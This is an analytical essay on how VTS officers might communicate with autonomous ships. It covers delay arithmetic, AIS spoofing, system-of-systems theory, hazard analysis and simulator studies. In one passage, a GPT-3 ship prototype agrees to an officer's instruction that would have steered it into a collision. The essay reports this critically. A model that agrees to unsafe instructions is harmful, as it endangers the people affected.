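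If the *Cedar* needs 0.4 nautical miles of the remaining distance to stop or turn away safely, only 0.1 nautical miles, or 36 seconds, is left for talking. If an operator in an ROC answers for the ship and takes 20 seconds each time, two rounds last 220 seconds, and the ship travels 0.61 nautical miles. It is then 0.39 nautical miles from the channel, about 20 metres past the last point where it could safely stop or turn away.

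If *D* is the distance to the channel, *S* the ship's stopping distance, *v* its speed and *t* the time per round, the parties can complete (*D* − *S*) ÷ (*v* × *t*) rounds, rounded down.

| Distance at first message | Time per round | Distance per round | Complete rounds possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 90 seconds | 0.25 nautical miles | 2 |
| 1 nautical mile | 110 seconds | 0.31 nautical miles | 1 |
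| 2 nautical miles | 110 seconds | 0.31 nautical miles | 5 |

The 90 seconds and the stopping distance are invented, and the 20 seconds is the upper end of the reply delay scripted for the remote centre in Baldauf and colleagues' simulator study. The distance shrinks faster when two ships approach each other. In that study, VTS officers told the remotely controlled ship to alter course when the ships were 3.7 nautical miles apart and eight minutes from their closest point. At that rate, 90 seconds brings them about 0.7 nautical miles closer together.

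Delay is also a problem with voice communication. CHIRP points out that crews often overlook the reaction time that a radio call takes up. One of the simulator officers found that slow replies kept the channel occupied and that other ships would start their own calls before the reply came. Those calls could delay the reply further or come between it and the question.

Two programs could exchange proposals much faster than people, but they could also keep rejecting each other's proposals until the ship ran out of room. Limiting the number of rounds would prevent this if the software then called a person or slowed the ship while it still had room. Starting earlier helps more, as the last row of the table shows. *The contribution of Vessel Traffic Services to safe coexistence* argues that VTS should do this by planning traffic and resolving situations sooner instead of dealing with them ad hoc.

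### Trust in fluent replies

An officer can stop checking a ship's replies because they are fluent. If the ship answers correctly for weeks, the officer may compare fewer answers with the radar and then miss a wrong one that is worded just as confidently. So far this is only plausible. Most of the people who tried the GPT-3 prototype intended to keep watching the ship whatever it told them, and some wanted a human operator to confirm its intentions. But the system was unfamiliar to them and made obvious mistakes. Officers would have less reason to stay suspicious of a better system that made fewer.

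The software can also agree to dangerous requests. A ship's officer told the prototype to change course and increase to maximum speed, and it agreed. He then remarked that he had indirectly told the ship to crash into him. A master may refuse a VTS instruction for safety reasons, but software that agrees with every caller never does. A current language model might well object to a dangerous request, but the navigation software should still check each proposed movement against the surrounding traffic.

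### False and altered messages

Ships can be misled without an attacker. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency warns that faulty data entered into one ship's AIS can mislead others. It also describes a collision between two ships after one of them agreed by radio to a starboard-to-starboard passing with someone on an unidentified third vessel instead of the ship it was approaching. A data link with verified addresses would make such mistaken identity less likely, which is an advantage over voice.

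Deliberate deception adds to the risk. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a paper on certifying MASS, notes that ships often combine AIS with other sensors because AIS is known to be open to spoofing. In a hypothetical case, a false AIS position shows a vessel ahead of the *Cedar*. The navigation software slows the ship, the officer asks why, and it replies that it is avoiding traffic. An officer who sees no matching radar echo can recognise that the position is false. If the ship and an automated VTS both relied on AIS, their data would agree and neither would raise an alarm.

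### What other ships no longer hear

When the officer told the *Alder* by radio to wait until 14:30, the *Birch* could hear the instruction and could have objected if it conflicted with its own departure. IALA acknowledges that it developed its VTS standards on the assumption that everyone keeps track of traffic by listening to the radio. Other ships lose that awareness when messages go over an addressed data link, because only the addressee receives them.

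When a VTS centre and a ship exchange data instead of speaking by radio, other ships can't overhear them, and this can cause an accident even if both parties understand the exchange perfectly. For example, the centre and the *Cedar* agree by data that the *Cedar* will enter the fairway at 14:10. The crew of the *Birch* hears nothing on the radio and concludes the fairway is free. The officer sees the agreement on the screen and assumes the *Birch*'s crew knows about it. The *Birch* leaves its berth, and the two ships meet in the bend.

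Addressed messages remove the chance to overhear. It is less clear how much this reduces safety, a question aviation researchers have also studied in data-link experiments. Overhearing doesn't always help. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, before a collision in 2014 the navigating officers of two ships made an agreement by radio in a language that a relieving officer on one of them could not understand. Crews also have to pick out what matters to them from everything else on the channel.

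Hodne and Skåden propose letting a sender address one ship, a chosen group, every ship within a marked area, or all ships. This would reduce irrelevant messages, but the sender would have to predict who needs each message and could leave out a ship that does. On VHF, everyone listening to the channel hears the message and decides whether it is relevant. A VTS centre could reduce the risk of leaving a ship out by sending every confirmed movement to all ships in the area while keeping the negotiation private. It would still need voice to reach small craft that have no data equipment.

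### The case for a person in the loop

Designers can verify software only for situations they have thought of. If a ferry loses power across a fairway while sailing boats fill the water beside it, an officer can telephone the harbour master, find a tug and hold other ships back, even if no procedure covers that combination. Officers also recognise when an irregular solution has worked. In Baldauf and colleagues' simulator, one officer was glad that a ship had turned to port, against the rules, because the turn resolved the situation.

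That freedom can also cause accidents. In both the 2014 collision and the one that followed an agreement with the wrong ship, people had negotiated manoeuvres contrary to the collision regulations. The agency concludes that the ships in the second collision would have passed clear, despite the mistaken identity, if they had agreed on a manoeuvre that complied. Human judgement is therefore more valuable where the rules leave the answer open than where it replaces a rule that would have worked.

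People can also repair a misunderstanding by changing the question, as the officer did when he asked the prototype for its destination. Software can ask for clarification, but it first has to detect that something is wrong, and in the examples of the plausible wrong number and the phantom vessel there is no sign of an error. A person can help in those cases only if they have independent information, such as the radar picture or a memory of what the ship reported an hour ago.

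The master of a MASS remains responsible for it, but Zhang and colleagues note that accountability becomes difficult if users cannot understand or explain an automated decision. Together these points support giving a named person enough information, time and authority to refuse. But they do not require every message to wait for that person, because a master can be responsible for a ship without approving each report of its draught.

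### The case against

The delay calculation is already an argument against requiring approval, because a person took up most of the time in each round. People also have limited attention. *MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025) reports that MUNIN, a European research project, suggested a maximum of six ships per remote operator. If two of the six need a decision at once, one has to wait, and an alert from a third may go unnoticed.

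Routine approval may also achieve little. If a centre handles 60 messages an hour and an officer spends 30 seconds checking each, checking takes half of the officer's time. If one message in 500 is wrong, an error appears about every eight hours. If the officer catches half of these errors, catching each one takes more than eight hours of checking. That may be worthwhile for a clearance into an occupied fairway, but hardly for a draught report that software can compare with the ship's earlier ones.

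These invented figures also show why approval might become a habit. An officer who has found nothing wrong in several hundred messages has little reason to examine the next one closely. Officers who only supervise also get less practice at negotiating with ships and reorganising traffic, so they could lose the skills they would need when the software fails. Both effects are plausible for VTS, but how fast they would develop depends on the officers' workload, the practice they get and the errors they meet.

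Estimates cited by Zhang and colleagues attribute 89 to 96 per cent of collisions to human error, which some advocates give as a reason to automate. Software would not necessarily prevent that share, because people would still design, supervise and repair the automated system. The estimates also leave out the collisions that people avert.

### Supervision, parallel channels and routine automation

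A human on the loop still has to intervene in time. Braga and Fjørtoft use two quantities to describe the time available. The maximum response time runs from the system's call for help to an appropriate response by the operator. The response deadline is the shortest time between when the system detects a possible problem and when it must start its fallback procedure. Supervision works only if the maximum response time is shorter than the response deadline.

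One illustrative set of limits for normal operation has a response time below 20 seconds and a deadline below 30 seconds. An ROC operator who responds in 20 seconds would meet a deadline just under 30 seconds, but a VTS officer who needs 90 seconds would miss it and would then still have to reach the ROC. The VTS officer should therefore not be the only supervisor of fast events, but can still notice a slowly developing conflict that the ship's own system has missed. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the system does not call for help with a problem it has not detected.

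Sending a message by both voice and data could make up for some of what each channel lacks. The officer sends the clearance as data, so the numbers arrive intact, and also speaks it, so other ships hear it. IALA's draft suggests this as a way to deliver the same message to everyone. It takes more time, and the two versions may differ. If the data gives 14:30 but the ship's AI system interprets the spoken time as 14:13, the system needs a rule for which to follow, or an instruction to wait until the officer resolves the difference.

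The comparison also helps only if the channels fail independently. If software produces both versions from the same wrong data field, they will agree. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, a transmitting VHF voice radio can also temporarily block AIS with no obvious sign to users, even when the equipment is installed to standard. Speaking a message could therefore delay a position update or cause the loss of a safety message sent at the same time.

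Machine-to-machine exchange suits reports that have defined fields, are not urgent and can be checked independently, such as arrival times, draughts and receipts. The software should bring in a person when a value conflicts with an earlier report, when a message contains free text that affects safety, when a ship cannot comply, or when the parties still disagree after a set number of rounds. Even with routine messages, software is more likely than an officer to repeat a mistake. A program that misreads a field may do so for every ship that sends it, until someone notices the pattern.

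## Mixed traffic modelled as a system of systems

In a busy port approach, a VTS officer may clear one ship while a pilot boards another, a tug leaves its berth and an ROC hands a MASS back to its software. Even if each of these exchanges goes well, the traffic can still become dangerous, because nobody designed it or runs it as a whole. Engineers call this a system of systems, meaning that different parties run its components independently but the components depend on one another for the result.

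### Which parts are systems in their own right

Almost any machine contains smaller machines, so the term "system of systems" needs a narrower definition. Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998) proposes two criteria. Components have operational independence if they could still do useful work after being separated. They have managerial independence if their owners actually run them separately, at least partly for their own purposes. Maier rejected geographic distribution as a criterion because an air defence network under one command is a single system whether it fits on a warship or covers hundreds of square miles. IEEE's overview, *Systems Of Systems*, nevertheless lists distribution as a key characteristic, along with evolutionary development and emergent behaviour, which arises only when the parts interact.

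| Component | Useful work on its own? | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional ship | Yes; its crew can navigate without a VTS | Shipping company |
| Tug | Yes; it can work for any ship | Towage company or port |
| Pilot | Only with a ship to guide | Pilot service, normally under the government |
| VTS centre | Only with ships to serve, but it needs no particular ship | Government authority |
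| MASS | Depends on how well it can navigate without its ROC | Shipping company |
| ROC | Only with a ship to control | Shipping company or a contractor |

In *A socio-technical perspective on the future Vessel Traffic Services*, Relling, Praetorius and Hareide (2019) applied Maier's two criteria to what they call the maritime traffic system, which comprises bridge teams, pilots, VTS and the organisations that influence their decisions. They concluded that it meets both. They concede that VTS and pilots have no function without ships, but count them as independent because neither relies on another component to work. That is a generous reading of Maier, who requires components to fulfil a purpose on their own. A better argument is that a VTS centre keeps operating if any one ship, tug or ROC leaves the system.

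A MASS and its ROC are harder to classify. If the ship can only stop and wait when the link fails, the two cannot operate independently, and it makes more sense to treat them as one system connected by radio. But the shipping company may hire another firm to run the ROC, which puts that one system under two managements. Maier observed that projects which meet only one of his criteria are typically troubled, and gave the example of the International Space Station, whose parts came from separate national agencies. The station needed a Russian component to stay in orbit, but the organisation in overall charge had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on time. A shipowner whose vessel cannot navigate without a contractor's ROC would have a similar problem.

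A VTS area also has the other characteristics on IEEE's list. Its parts may be in different countries. It develops piecemeal because owners adopt new equipment at different times. It also produces behaviour that nobody planned, such as a queue at a bend when several ships adjust their speed to catch the same tide.

### How much authority the VTS has

Maier distinguished directed, collaborative and virtual systems of systems. Later classifications, including the one IEEE summarises, add an acknowledged type.

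| Type | Central authority | Does it fit a VTS area? |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole, and the parts normally put its purposes before their own | No; ships sail for their owners, and masters decide how to manoeuvre |
| Acknowledged | The whole has recognised objectives, but central authority is limited | Yes, where participation is compulsory |
| Collaborative | The parts cooperate more or less voluntarily, and the centre cannot compel them | Yes, where participation is voluntary |
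| Virtual | There is no central authority or agreed purpose | No; a VTS has a legal basis and stated tasks |

Relling and colleagues classify maritime traffic as a collaborative system of systems, the nearest fit among Maier's original types. "Acknowledged" fits better in territorial waters where participation is compulsory, because a VTS can issue binding instructions there, although a master may refuse them for safety reasons.

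This gives the VTS some authority over how ships move but little over how their owners design them. According to *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, the owner of a directed system may have the power and money to require changes to its parts. In acknowledged and collaborative systems, the owners of the parts decide on changes. A VTS can therefore tell the *Cedar* to wait outside the fairway, but it cannot make the ship's ROC replace software that responds too slowly. It would have to persuade the company or ask the government for a rule.

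Maier warns that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will expect more control than they have. Designers of traffic-planning software would make this mistake if they assumed that every ship would accept its assigned time. One master who refused for safety reasons could disrupt the plan for every ship behind.

Some would like to give the VTS more power. At an online workshop that IALA (2021) held for 109 participants from 29 countries, one group asked whether a VTS should be able to take control of a remotely controlled ship in an emergency, or when the ship's ROC loses contact with it. Giving a VTS this power would move its area towards the directed type. VTS centres would also need people who can steer ships, and the law would have to settle who is liable when VTS staff steer one.

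### VTS as the control function

Relling and colleagues take a socio-technical approach, which means designing the people, the technology and the organisation together. They describe VTS as the control system of maritime traffic, where control means producing a stable result rather than steering ships. That result is traffic that stays safe and efficient even though individual ships behave differently.

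The VTS cannot decide how many ships arrive or what equipment they have, so it must choose what to control. Relling and colleagues, following Maier, warn that trying to control too much will fail because the VTS lacks the authority, while controlling too little will leave a collection of ships that no longer work as a system. Maier's example of a good choice is the MPEG standard for digital video, which specified how to decompress a video stream but left companies free to compete on how to compress it. A VTS could similarly require every ship to send its route in the same format, without prescribing the software that plans it.

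Relling and colleagues expected autonomous ships to follow formal rules well but to cope poorly with the informal ways mariners share their intentions by voice, so they wanted the VTS to consider other interfaces. They wrote this in 2019, before language models could hold a fluent conversation, so the difference may now be smaller.

Their model also covers the organisation behind the VTS officer. For Norway, it runs from the individual officer through the crew on duty and the centre's manager to the Norwegian Coastal Administration and the transport ministry. A change at one level affects the others. For example, if an officer had to approve every clearance by data, the manager would need enough staff to do this promptly, and the administration might have to change its procedures. Relling and colleagues want people from all these levels to help design the future VTS. Otherwise, a group of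 officers might drop a good idea because current regulations forbid it, when someone at the level above could propose changing them.

### Enough responses for the traffic

Whether a controller can keep the result stable depends partly on how many different responses it has. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, expressed this limit in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states that something can take. Suppose that *D* different disturbances can occur, that the controller has *R* responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The number of different outcomes, *O*, then has a lower limit:

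*O* ≥ *D* ÷ *R*

In base-2 logarithms, which measure variety in bits, this becomes log₂ *O* ≥ log₂ *D* − log₂ *R*. To get the one desired outcome every time, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

For example, a ship must enter the Norhaven fairway in a gap between two others. Depending on when it arrives, it needs to wait 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 minutes. The VTS software can send only two messages, "proceed" and "wait 15 minutes".

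| Wait needed | Result of "proceed" | Result of "wait 15 minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | In the gap | 15 minutes late |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes early | 10 minutes late |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes early | 5 minutes late |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes early | In the gap |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes early | 5 minutes early |
| 25 minutes | 25 minutes early | 10 minutes early |

With six disturbances and two responses, at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 different outcomes remain, and only one of them puts the ship in the gap. Even with the best choices, the software can place the ship correctly in only two of the six cases.

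One solution is to add responses. Software can do this easily when the responses differ only in a number, such as a waiting time calculated to the second. An officer has more variety when the situation calls for a kind of response that the designers never listed, but less when twenty ships need new times at once. The law therefore does not by itself favour people. The title of Relling's field study of VTS officers includes the phrase "only human performance absorbs human performance", which claims that people are the necessary source of variety, but counting responses does not settle whether this is true.

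Another solution is to reduce the variety of the traffic. *A systems perspective on maritime autonomy*, a presentation of Relling's doctoral project from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, proposes routes reserved for autonomous ships, time slots, and more standard routes for conventional ships. It also suggests moving pilot boarding places away from crossings and congestion. If slots meant ships only ever waited 0 or 15 minutes, the two messages would be enough. However, some ships would wait even when the fairway was free, and leisure craft would probably not keep to the slots.

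The VTS can also let the ship supply the variety. The presentation lists "condition-based clearances" among its measures. If the VTS told the ship to enter after the *Birch* had passed a certain buoy, one message would cover all six cases, because the ship would adjust its own waiting time. The inequality would no longer apply to the VTS alone, since the same message would give the same good outcome for different disturbances. VTS already relies on masters to adjust like this when it states the result it wants and leaves the manoeuvre to them. With a MASS, the navigation software or the ROC would have to identify the *Birch* and recognise when it had passed the buoy.

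### An automated traffic management system

*An Outlook on the Future Marine Traffic Management System for Autonomous Ships* (Martelli, Virdis and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving much of the controller's work to software. Its design connects ships, sensors, AI algorithms and a shore control centre.

The data come from sensors on the ships and around the waterway, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. AI algorithms on the ships, at the centre or in both places detect and classify obstacles and predict how other vessels will move. The centre combines the results with data from the ships and sends each ship a navigation strategy. If a ship's own system detects a risk of collision, a routing algorithm calculates an evasive route as a series of positions and times. The algorithm accounts for the weather and what the ship's engine and rudder can do. The ship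 shares and coordinates this route with the VTS, and another module then steers the ship along it.

An orchestration platform keeps a directory of available sensors, monitors which algorithms are running, and allocates communication capacity so that urgent data arrive in time.

People at the centre monitor the traffic with augmented-reality displays and plan manual interventions in case something fails. In an emergency they might also command ships remotely. They would normally be on the loop, since the software can calculate and carry out an evasive manoeuvre without their approval. They would therefore take over after the automation has failed, when their displays may show an incomplete picture.

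This shore centre would combine the work of a VTS and an ROC. It would come close to running a directed system of systems for the autonomous ships, but the masters of conventional ships would keep their own authority. In one of Martelli and colleagues' examples, two autonomous ships run AI algorithms while a crewed ship nearby measures and stores data about its surroundings. The centre might include the crewed ship in its plan, but the plan would work only if the master followed it or the software could adapt quickly when the master did not.

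Martelli and colleagues let each ship use its own equipment to avoid collisions if part of the traffic system breaks down, though they acknowledge that the result would be worse without coordination. Maier recommends such fallbacks and describes air defence networks that can still operate when reduced to a single gunner with binoculars. He also notes that a system of systems always costs more than a single system built for the same purpose, because its parts duplicate one another's abilities. Removing the radar from a MASS and relying on the VTS picture would save money, but the ship would be blind whenever the link failed.

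The design remains a proposal. Martelli and colleagues recommend testing it with model ships and digital simulations of them, first in open water, then in a crowded channel under VTS coordination, and finally in the same channel with the VTS out of action. Until such tests are done, the design is not evidence that automated coordination is safer than coordination by an officer using a radio.

### Links that nobody runs as a whole

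The participants in IALA's workshop concluded that MASS will need a communication "system of systems". They suggested it could include VHF and longer-range radio, VDES, satellites and 5G mobile networks. Such a system fits Maier's criteria because satellite and mobile operators run their networks for many other customers and would continue to do so even if no ships used them.

No single link works for the whole voyage. According to Martelli and colleagues, low-orbit satellites add only about 10 milliseconds of delay but may not suit crowded areas such as harbours. Mobile networks can carry enough data near the coast, but all of it passes through the provider's infrastructure. A MASS approaching port may therefore have to switch links just as its exchanges with the VTS become more frequent.

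Sharing these networks also makes it hard to guarantee when a message will arrive. Maier explains that the internet forwards data on a best-effort basis. This let people add services such as internet telephony without anyone's cooperation, but those services could not promise a maximum delay. Centrally controlled telephone networks could offer such guarantees but adapted more slowly. Martelli and colleagues want their platform to use internet protocols and still meet strict limits on delay. The platform could prioritise urgent messages on links it manages, but not inside a satellite company's network.

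Separate links can also share a weak point. A satellite service and a mobile network may both reach the ROC through the same cable into the building, and if a digger cuts that cable, the ship loses both at once.

### A hazard without a faulty part

SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)* explains why dangerous interactions can go unnoticed. Large existing systems have so many functions and so much data that testing every possible path through them takes too much time and money. Unintended interactions between functions that different systems provide can then reduce safety.

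In an invented example, Norhaven has a waiting area beside its fairway with room for one ship. Three rules apply, each sensible by itself. If the *Cedar* loses contact with its ROC for two minutes, its approved fallback is to go to the waiting area and hold its position. When a ship stops answering, the VTS officer's procedure is to send the next ship to the waiting area to keep it clear of the silent one. The *Birch*, which has a crew on board, follows VTS instructions unless they appear unsafe.

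| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:08 | The *Cedar* loses every link to its ROC, including the relay for VHF voice |
| 14:10 | The officer, who has called the *Cedar* without success, sends the *Birch* to the waiting area |
| 14:10 | The *Cedar*'s software begins its fallback and heads for the same area |
| 14:11 | The *Birch* reads back the instruction and leaves the fairway |
| 14:13 | The officer recognises on radar where the *Cedar* is going |

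At 14:13 the *Birch* is moving at 8 knots between two shoals, 0.4 nautical miles from the waiting area. It needs 0.5 nautical miles to stop, so it can no longer stop before reaching the area. The officer cannot contact the *Cedar*. The *Cedar*'s collision avoidance or the *Birch*'s crew may still prevent an accident, but the ships no longer have the space that both rules depended on.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for such hazards by examining who controls what. The analyst first defines the accident to avoid, here a collision, and the hazard that could lead to it, here two ships in a space for one. The analyst then draws a diagram showing each controller, its commands and the information it receives. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon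 or continue it too long. For example, the command "Send the *Birch* to the waiting area" is unsafe if another ship is about to hold there.

The analyst must then explain why an officer might give that command. An officer might give it because the *Cedar*'s fallback is described in its approval papers but does not appear on the officer's screen. The analysis produces the requirement that the VTS must know where a MASS will go before it enters the fairway. Participants in IALA's workshop suggested an AIS message to show a ship's degree of autonomy. The officer would learn from it that the *Cedar* had no crew, but not where it would go.

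The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts with what people and systems do on an ordinary day. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control, and traces how normal variations in one affect the others. The analyst would list the waiting area as a resource for both "hold the *Cedar* after a lost link" and "keep traffic clear of a silent ship". The timing would show why nobody had noticed this overlap. If most interruptions last less than two minutes, the *Cedar* rarely begins its fallback, and both activities can work for months without needing the waiting area at the same time.

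Relling and colleagues consider such methods too slow and too dependent on detailed data for the early design of a future VTS. That objection is weaker when a particular MASS seeks entry to a particular port, because the fallback plan and the VTS procedures already exist. The number of combinations is a bigger problem. Ten ship designs with four fallbacks each and six VTS procedures give 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 pairs of fallback and procedure to check, and considering the tide or a second MASS would add more cases.

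Neither STPA nor FRAM shows how often the hazard would occur. That depends on how often the links fail for more than two minutes, how often another ship is close behind, and how often someone notices in time. Those figures have to come from trials and operating records. The models of Relling and Martelli and their colleagues can likewise show where control might be lost, or how a design might preserve it, but not how often either happens.

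The port could prevent this conflict by reserving a separate place for MASS that lose contact, or by having VTS software compare every proposed waiting place with the fallback plans of ships nearby. Both measures require the *Cedar*'s company to disclose its fallback plan, and the government could make disclosure a condition of entry. Another human approval would not have helped, because the VTS officer was already in the loop and approved the instruction that created the conflict, while the operator in the ROC could do nothing without a link. By 14:13, only the people on board the *Birch* could still act directly.

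## What simulator studies and interviews with VTS officers found

In the Norhaven example, the officer sends the *Birch* to the waiting area two minutes after the *Cedar* loses its links. A real officer might wait longer, or hold every ship in the fairway. To learn how officers respond to automated ships, researchers have tested them in simulators, interviewed them and watched them at work. Each experiment included only two to 16 VTS officers, and researchers often stood in for the technology by following a script.

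### Data exchange between people

Some of this research deals with crewed ships that share data with the shore. Sea Traffic Management (STM), a European project, developed route exchange and related services. According to Solent University's *Sea Traffic Management*, the project's planners expected ships and shore centres to share a view of the traffic and do less administrative work. They tested complex encounters on a network of simulators with 30 crewed bridges.

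The researchers compared exercises with and without the STM tools. According to Seaways, a magazine for mariners, participants kept a workload diary during each exercise, filled in questionnaires and discussed the exercise afterwards. Observers also recorded their behaviour, and a separate safety analysis used an index from Chalmers University in Gothenburg.

Those bridges supplied data on mariners. For the shore side, *An evaluation of low-level automation navigation functions upon vessel traffic services work practices* (Aylward, Johannesson and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator study with 16 professional VTS officers. "Low-level" means that the software passes plans between people, who still make the decisions.

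The Danish Maritime Authority's *VTS in focus in new STM simulations* includes an interview about why one team chose qualitative methods. Few centres had real experience of STM, so the researchers saw little chance of collecting figures on VTS safety. Instead, they used interviews and workshops to look for hazards, and the simulations gave them concrete examples to discuss with officers.

Simulators also let researchers count the contacts between ship and shore, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing what each contact was for. Fewer radio calls may mean officers already have the routes they used to ask for, or that they have stopped checking. More calls may mean officers are resolving conflicts earlier, or that they are clearing up confusion about the data.

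Air traffic control has used data messages for longer. With controller–pilot data link, a controller selects a standard message, such as a new altitude, and the crew reads it on a screen. The crew can reply that they will comply, are unable to, or need more time. IALA's traffic clearance format has no "unable" status.

*Data-Link Communication Between Controllers and Pilots* (Kerns, 1991), a review of simulation studies, found that data-link exchanges took longer than voice exchanges but reduced the load on the radio channel. One international specification for oceanic airspace allows 240 seconds for a complete exchange, which controllers can accept because they keep aircraft far apart there. A ship at 10 knots would travel two-thirds of a nautical mile in that time, and it may have less room than that before a narrow channel.

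Pilots on a shared radio channel also overhear what controllers tell other aircraft. In *Identification of Important "Party Line" Information Elements*, Midkiff and Hansman (1992) asked airline crews which overheard information mattered to them, then scripted those items into a full flight simulation. The crews made good use of some items, but others they had called important hardly improved their awareness of the situation. Workload and the time available affected how much of the information they could use. Overheard information mattered most on and near the airport, so Midkiff and Hansman urged caution about introducing data link there.

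That last finding probably carries over to port approaches, where crews are busy and ships are close together, but the size of the effect may differ. Masters may lose more than pilots when they can no longer listen in, because masters have to keep their ships clear of one another, whereas air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances. But ships move slowly, which gives a crew more time to notice on radar what it did not hear. These aviation experiments also had people at both ends, so they provide little evidence of how well a controller would catch a mistake by software.

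### A remotely controlled ship in the traffic

Baldauf and colleagues recruited 14 active VTS officers from refresher courses in Warnemünde, Germany, in 2021 and 2022, and told them that one of the ships in a simulation had no crew. The simulator copied the equipment of a real VTS centre and showed the German Bight with medium traffic and good visibility. Each run lasted 30 minutes and included two ships on crossing courses with a risk of collision.

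In the first run, both ships had crews. In the second, a remote centre supposedly in Indonesia controlled one of them. Instructors steered the ships and played their officers, and a research assistant played the remote operator. The researchers published contact times for two of the 14 VTS officers. The times in the table show how long remained until the two ships would be closest.

| Officer and run | First contact | First instruction |
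|---|---|---|
| Officer A, both ships crewed | 12 minutes, 3.25 nautical miles apart | None; advice at 4 minutes, 1.6 nautical miles |
| Officer A, one ship remotely controlled | 17 minutes, 7.7 nautical miles | 8 minutes, 3.7 nautical miles |
| Officer B, both ships crewed | 12 minutes, 3.25 nautical miles | 4 minutes, 1.3 to 1.5 nautical miles |
| Officer B, one ship remotely controlled | 12 minutes, 5.3 nautical miles | 8 minutes, 3.7 nautical miles |

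Baldauf and colleagues conclude that officers acted earlier and more strictly when one ship was remotely controlled. Officer A did both. Officer B made first contact at the same time in both runs and gave an instruction in both, but gave it four minutes sooner to the remotely controlled ship. Both officers opened by asking the remote centre what its ship intended to do, whereas in the run with two crews they opened by giving information about the other ship.

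Another possible explanation for the earlier instructions is that the ships were approaching each other faster. Twelve minutes before their closest point, they were 3.25 nautical miles apart in the crewed run and 5.3 in Officer B's remote run, so they were closing at about 16 knots and 26 knots respectively, although the researchers describe the encounters as similar. The run with the remote centre also came second, when the officers had just seen a similar crossing go wrong.

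The officers' explanations support the researchers' conclusion better than the times do. One officer said he had called the ship much earlier because he trusted it and the operator in the remote centre less than a ship with a crew. He also admitted that he was not focusing on the approach to the river Weser. Another officer gave the ship about 80 per cent of his attention. Extra care with one ship may therefore reduce the attention given to others, but the published results do not show how well the officers handled the rest of the traffic.

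The officers' caution might also fade. The researchers suspect that some of it came from the ship's novelty, in which case officers would have more attention for other traffic again as they got used to the ship, but they might also become too relaxed. A single session cannot show which would happen, because either change would appear only after many uneventful encounters.

The slow replies that annoyed one officer were scripted, so his complaint shows how a delay affects the radio channel but not how quickly a real ROC would answer. Because a human gave the replies, the study tested communication with a remote operator, not with an AI system.

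### A digital assistant on the officer's screen

In the same period, Swedish researchers tested automation on the VTS side. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how four officers from two Swedish centres, with six to 18 years of VTS experience, tried an assistant that displayed short messages over the traffic image. Researchers triggered the messages from another computer, a method called "Wizard of Oz" because people behind the scenes do what the finished machine would do.

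One message reported that a ship had lost its AIS signal and gave an estimated position. The officer could close the message by pressing "Acknowledge". In other scenarios, the assistant first reported that a ship had left its intended route, then called for action, and finally acted on its own. The officers could also let it send information to ships. They did short exercises on single problems, then a 30-minute run that combined several, including shallow water, congestion and a dragging anchor.

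The officers found the messages relevant and liked how short they were, but objected to their timing and context. One officer was dealing with a ship dragging its anchor when the assistant alerted him that he had not looked at another area for 20 minutes, which he did not care about at the time. The messages also appeared away from the ships they described, so officers had to stop watching the traffic to read them.

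The four officers thought suggestions would help most under heavy stress. That is also when officers have the least time to check them. The four did not always agree with the assistant or understand the basis for its advice. If the advice is wrong, a busy officer may follow it because it is the only complete plan on the screen. The study did not test this, but a simulator study could by mixing bad suggestions with good ones.

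All four officers preferred VHF voice for urgent contact with a ship. One asked, "How do you know that someone has understood?" and pointed out that the wrong person might press "Acknowledge". An officer can hear hesitation or confusion in a voice reply and then repeat or rephrase the message. The officers wanted the screen to show separately when a message had been sent, received and acknowledged, though this would not show whether the watchkeeper was confused. IALA's clearance design partly provides these separate indications with its receipts.

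The VTS officers were open to some automation. They wanted an assistant that could follow radio conversations, take their requests and let them edit messages before it sent them. One complained that the system assigned him tasks when he wanted to be the one assigning them. Another suggested that a digital agent ashore might be a good partner for an autonomous ship, so that the communication would be between machines.

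Praetorius and colleagues studied only four officers, three of whom had already taken part in workshops for the project. Events also came faster than on a normal watch. Because the researchers decided when the assistant sent messages, the results show what officers want from such a system and where it might distract them, but not how well software could time the messages. The published analysis used notes, video and interviews and left the eye-tracking data for later, so it doesn't measure how long the messages drew the officers' eyes away from the traffic.

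### Software on the ship's side

VTS officers have exchanged messages with an AI system that represented a ship, but only in a small usability test. Two of the nine people who tried Hodne and Skåden's GPT-3 prototype were VTS officers. The scenario was set where the container ship *Godafoss* ran aground in Norway in 2011. An autonomous ship was on a collision course with another vessel partly hidden behind a skerry, a small rocky island, and the officer had to warn the autonomous ship.

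One officer first pressed the button for calling a human operator, which the researchers had disabled. He then dictated an instruction to slow down and meet the other vessel south of a rock, and had to correct transcription errors by hand. He was satisfied with the reply, although he noticed it lacked message markers. He also feared the system would require more clicking.

The other officer took the test while working in a VTS control room and received a satisfactory answer to a single typed instruction. He thought an operator in an ROC would still have to approve and monitor what the ship did. He also wanted the other vessel to know about the plan.

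Both answers are less impressive than they appear, because Hodne and Skåden had written into the model's instructions that the ship intended to slow down and let the other vessel pass. Their sample dialogue even included the 4-knot speed that the prototype offered one officer. The officers happened to request roughly what the researchers had already scripted, so the model never had to work out a safe plan or refuse an unsafe one.

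Even two successful exchanges would prove little, because a system that failed in three out of four exchanges would still get two in a row right about one time in 16. The nine participants gave the prototype a usability score of 67.5 out of 100, but they answered anonymously, so the VTS officers' opinions cannot be separated from those of the seven ship's officers.

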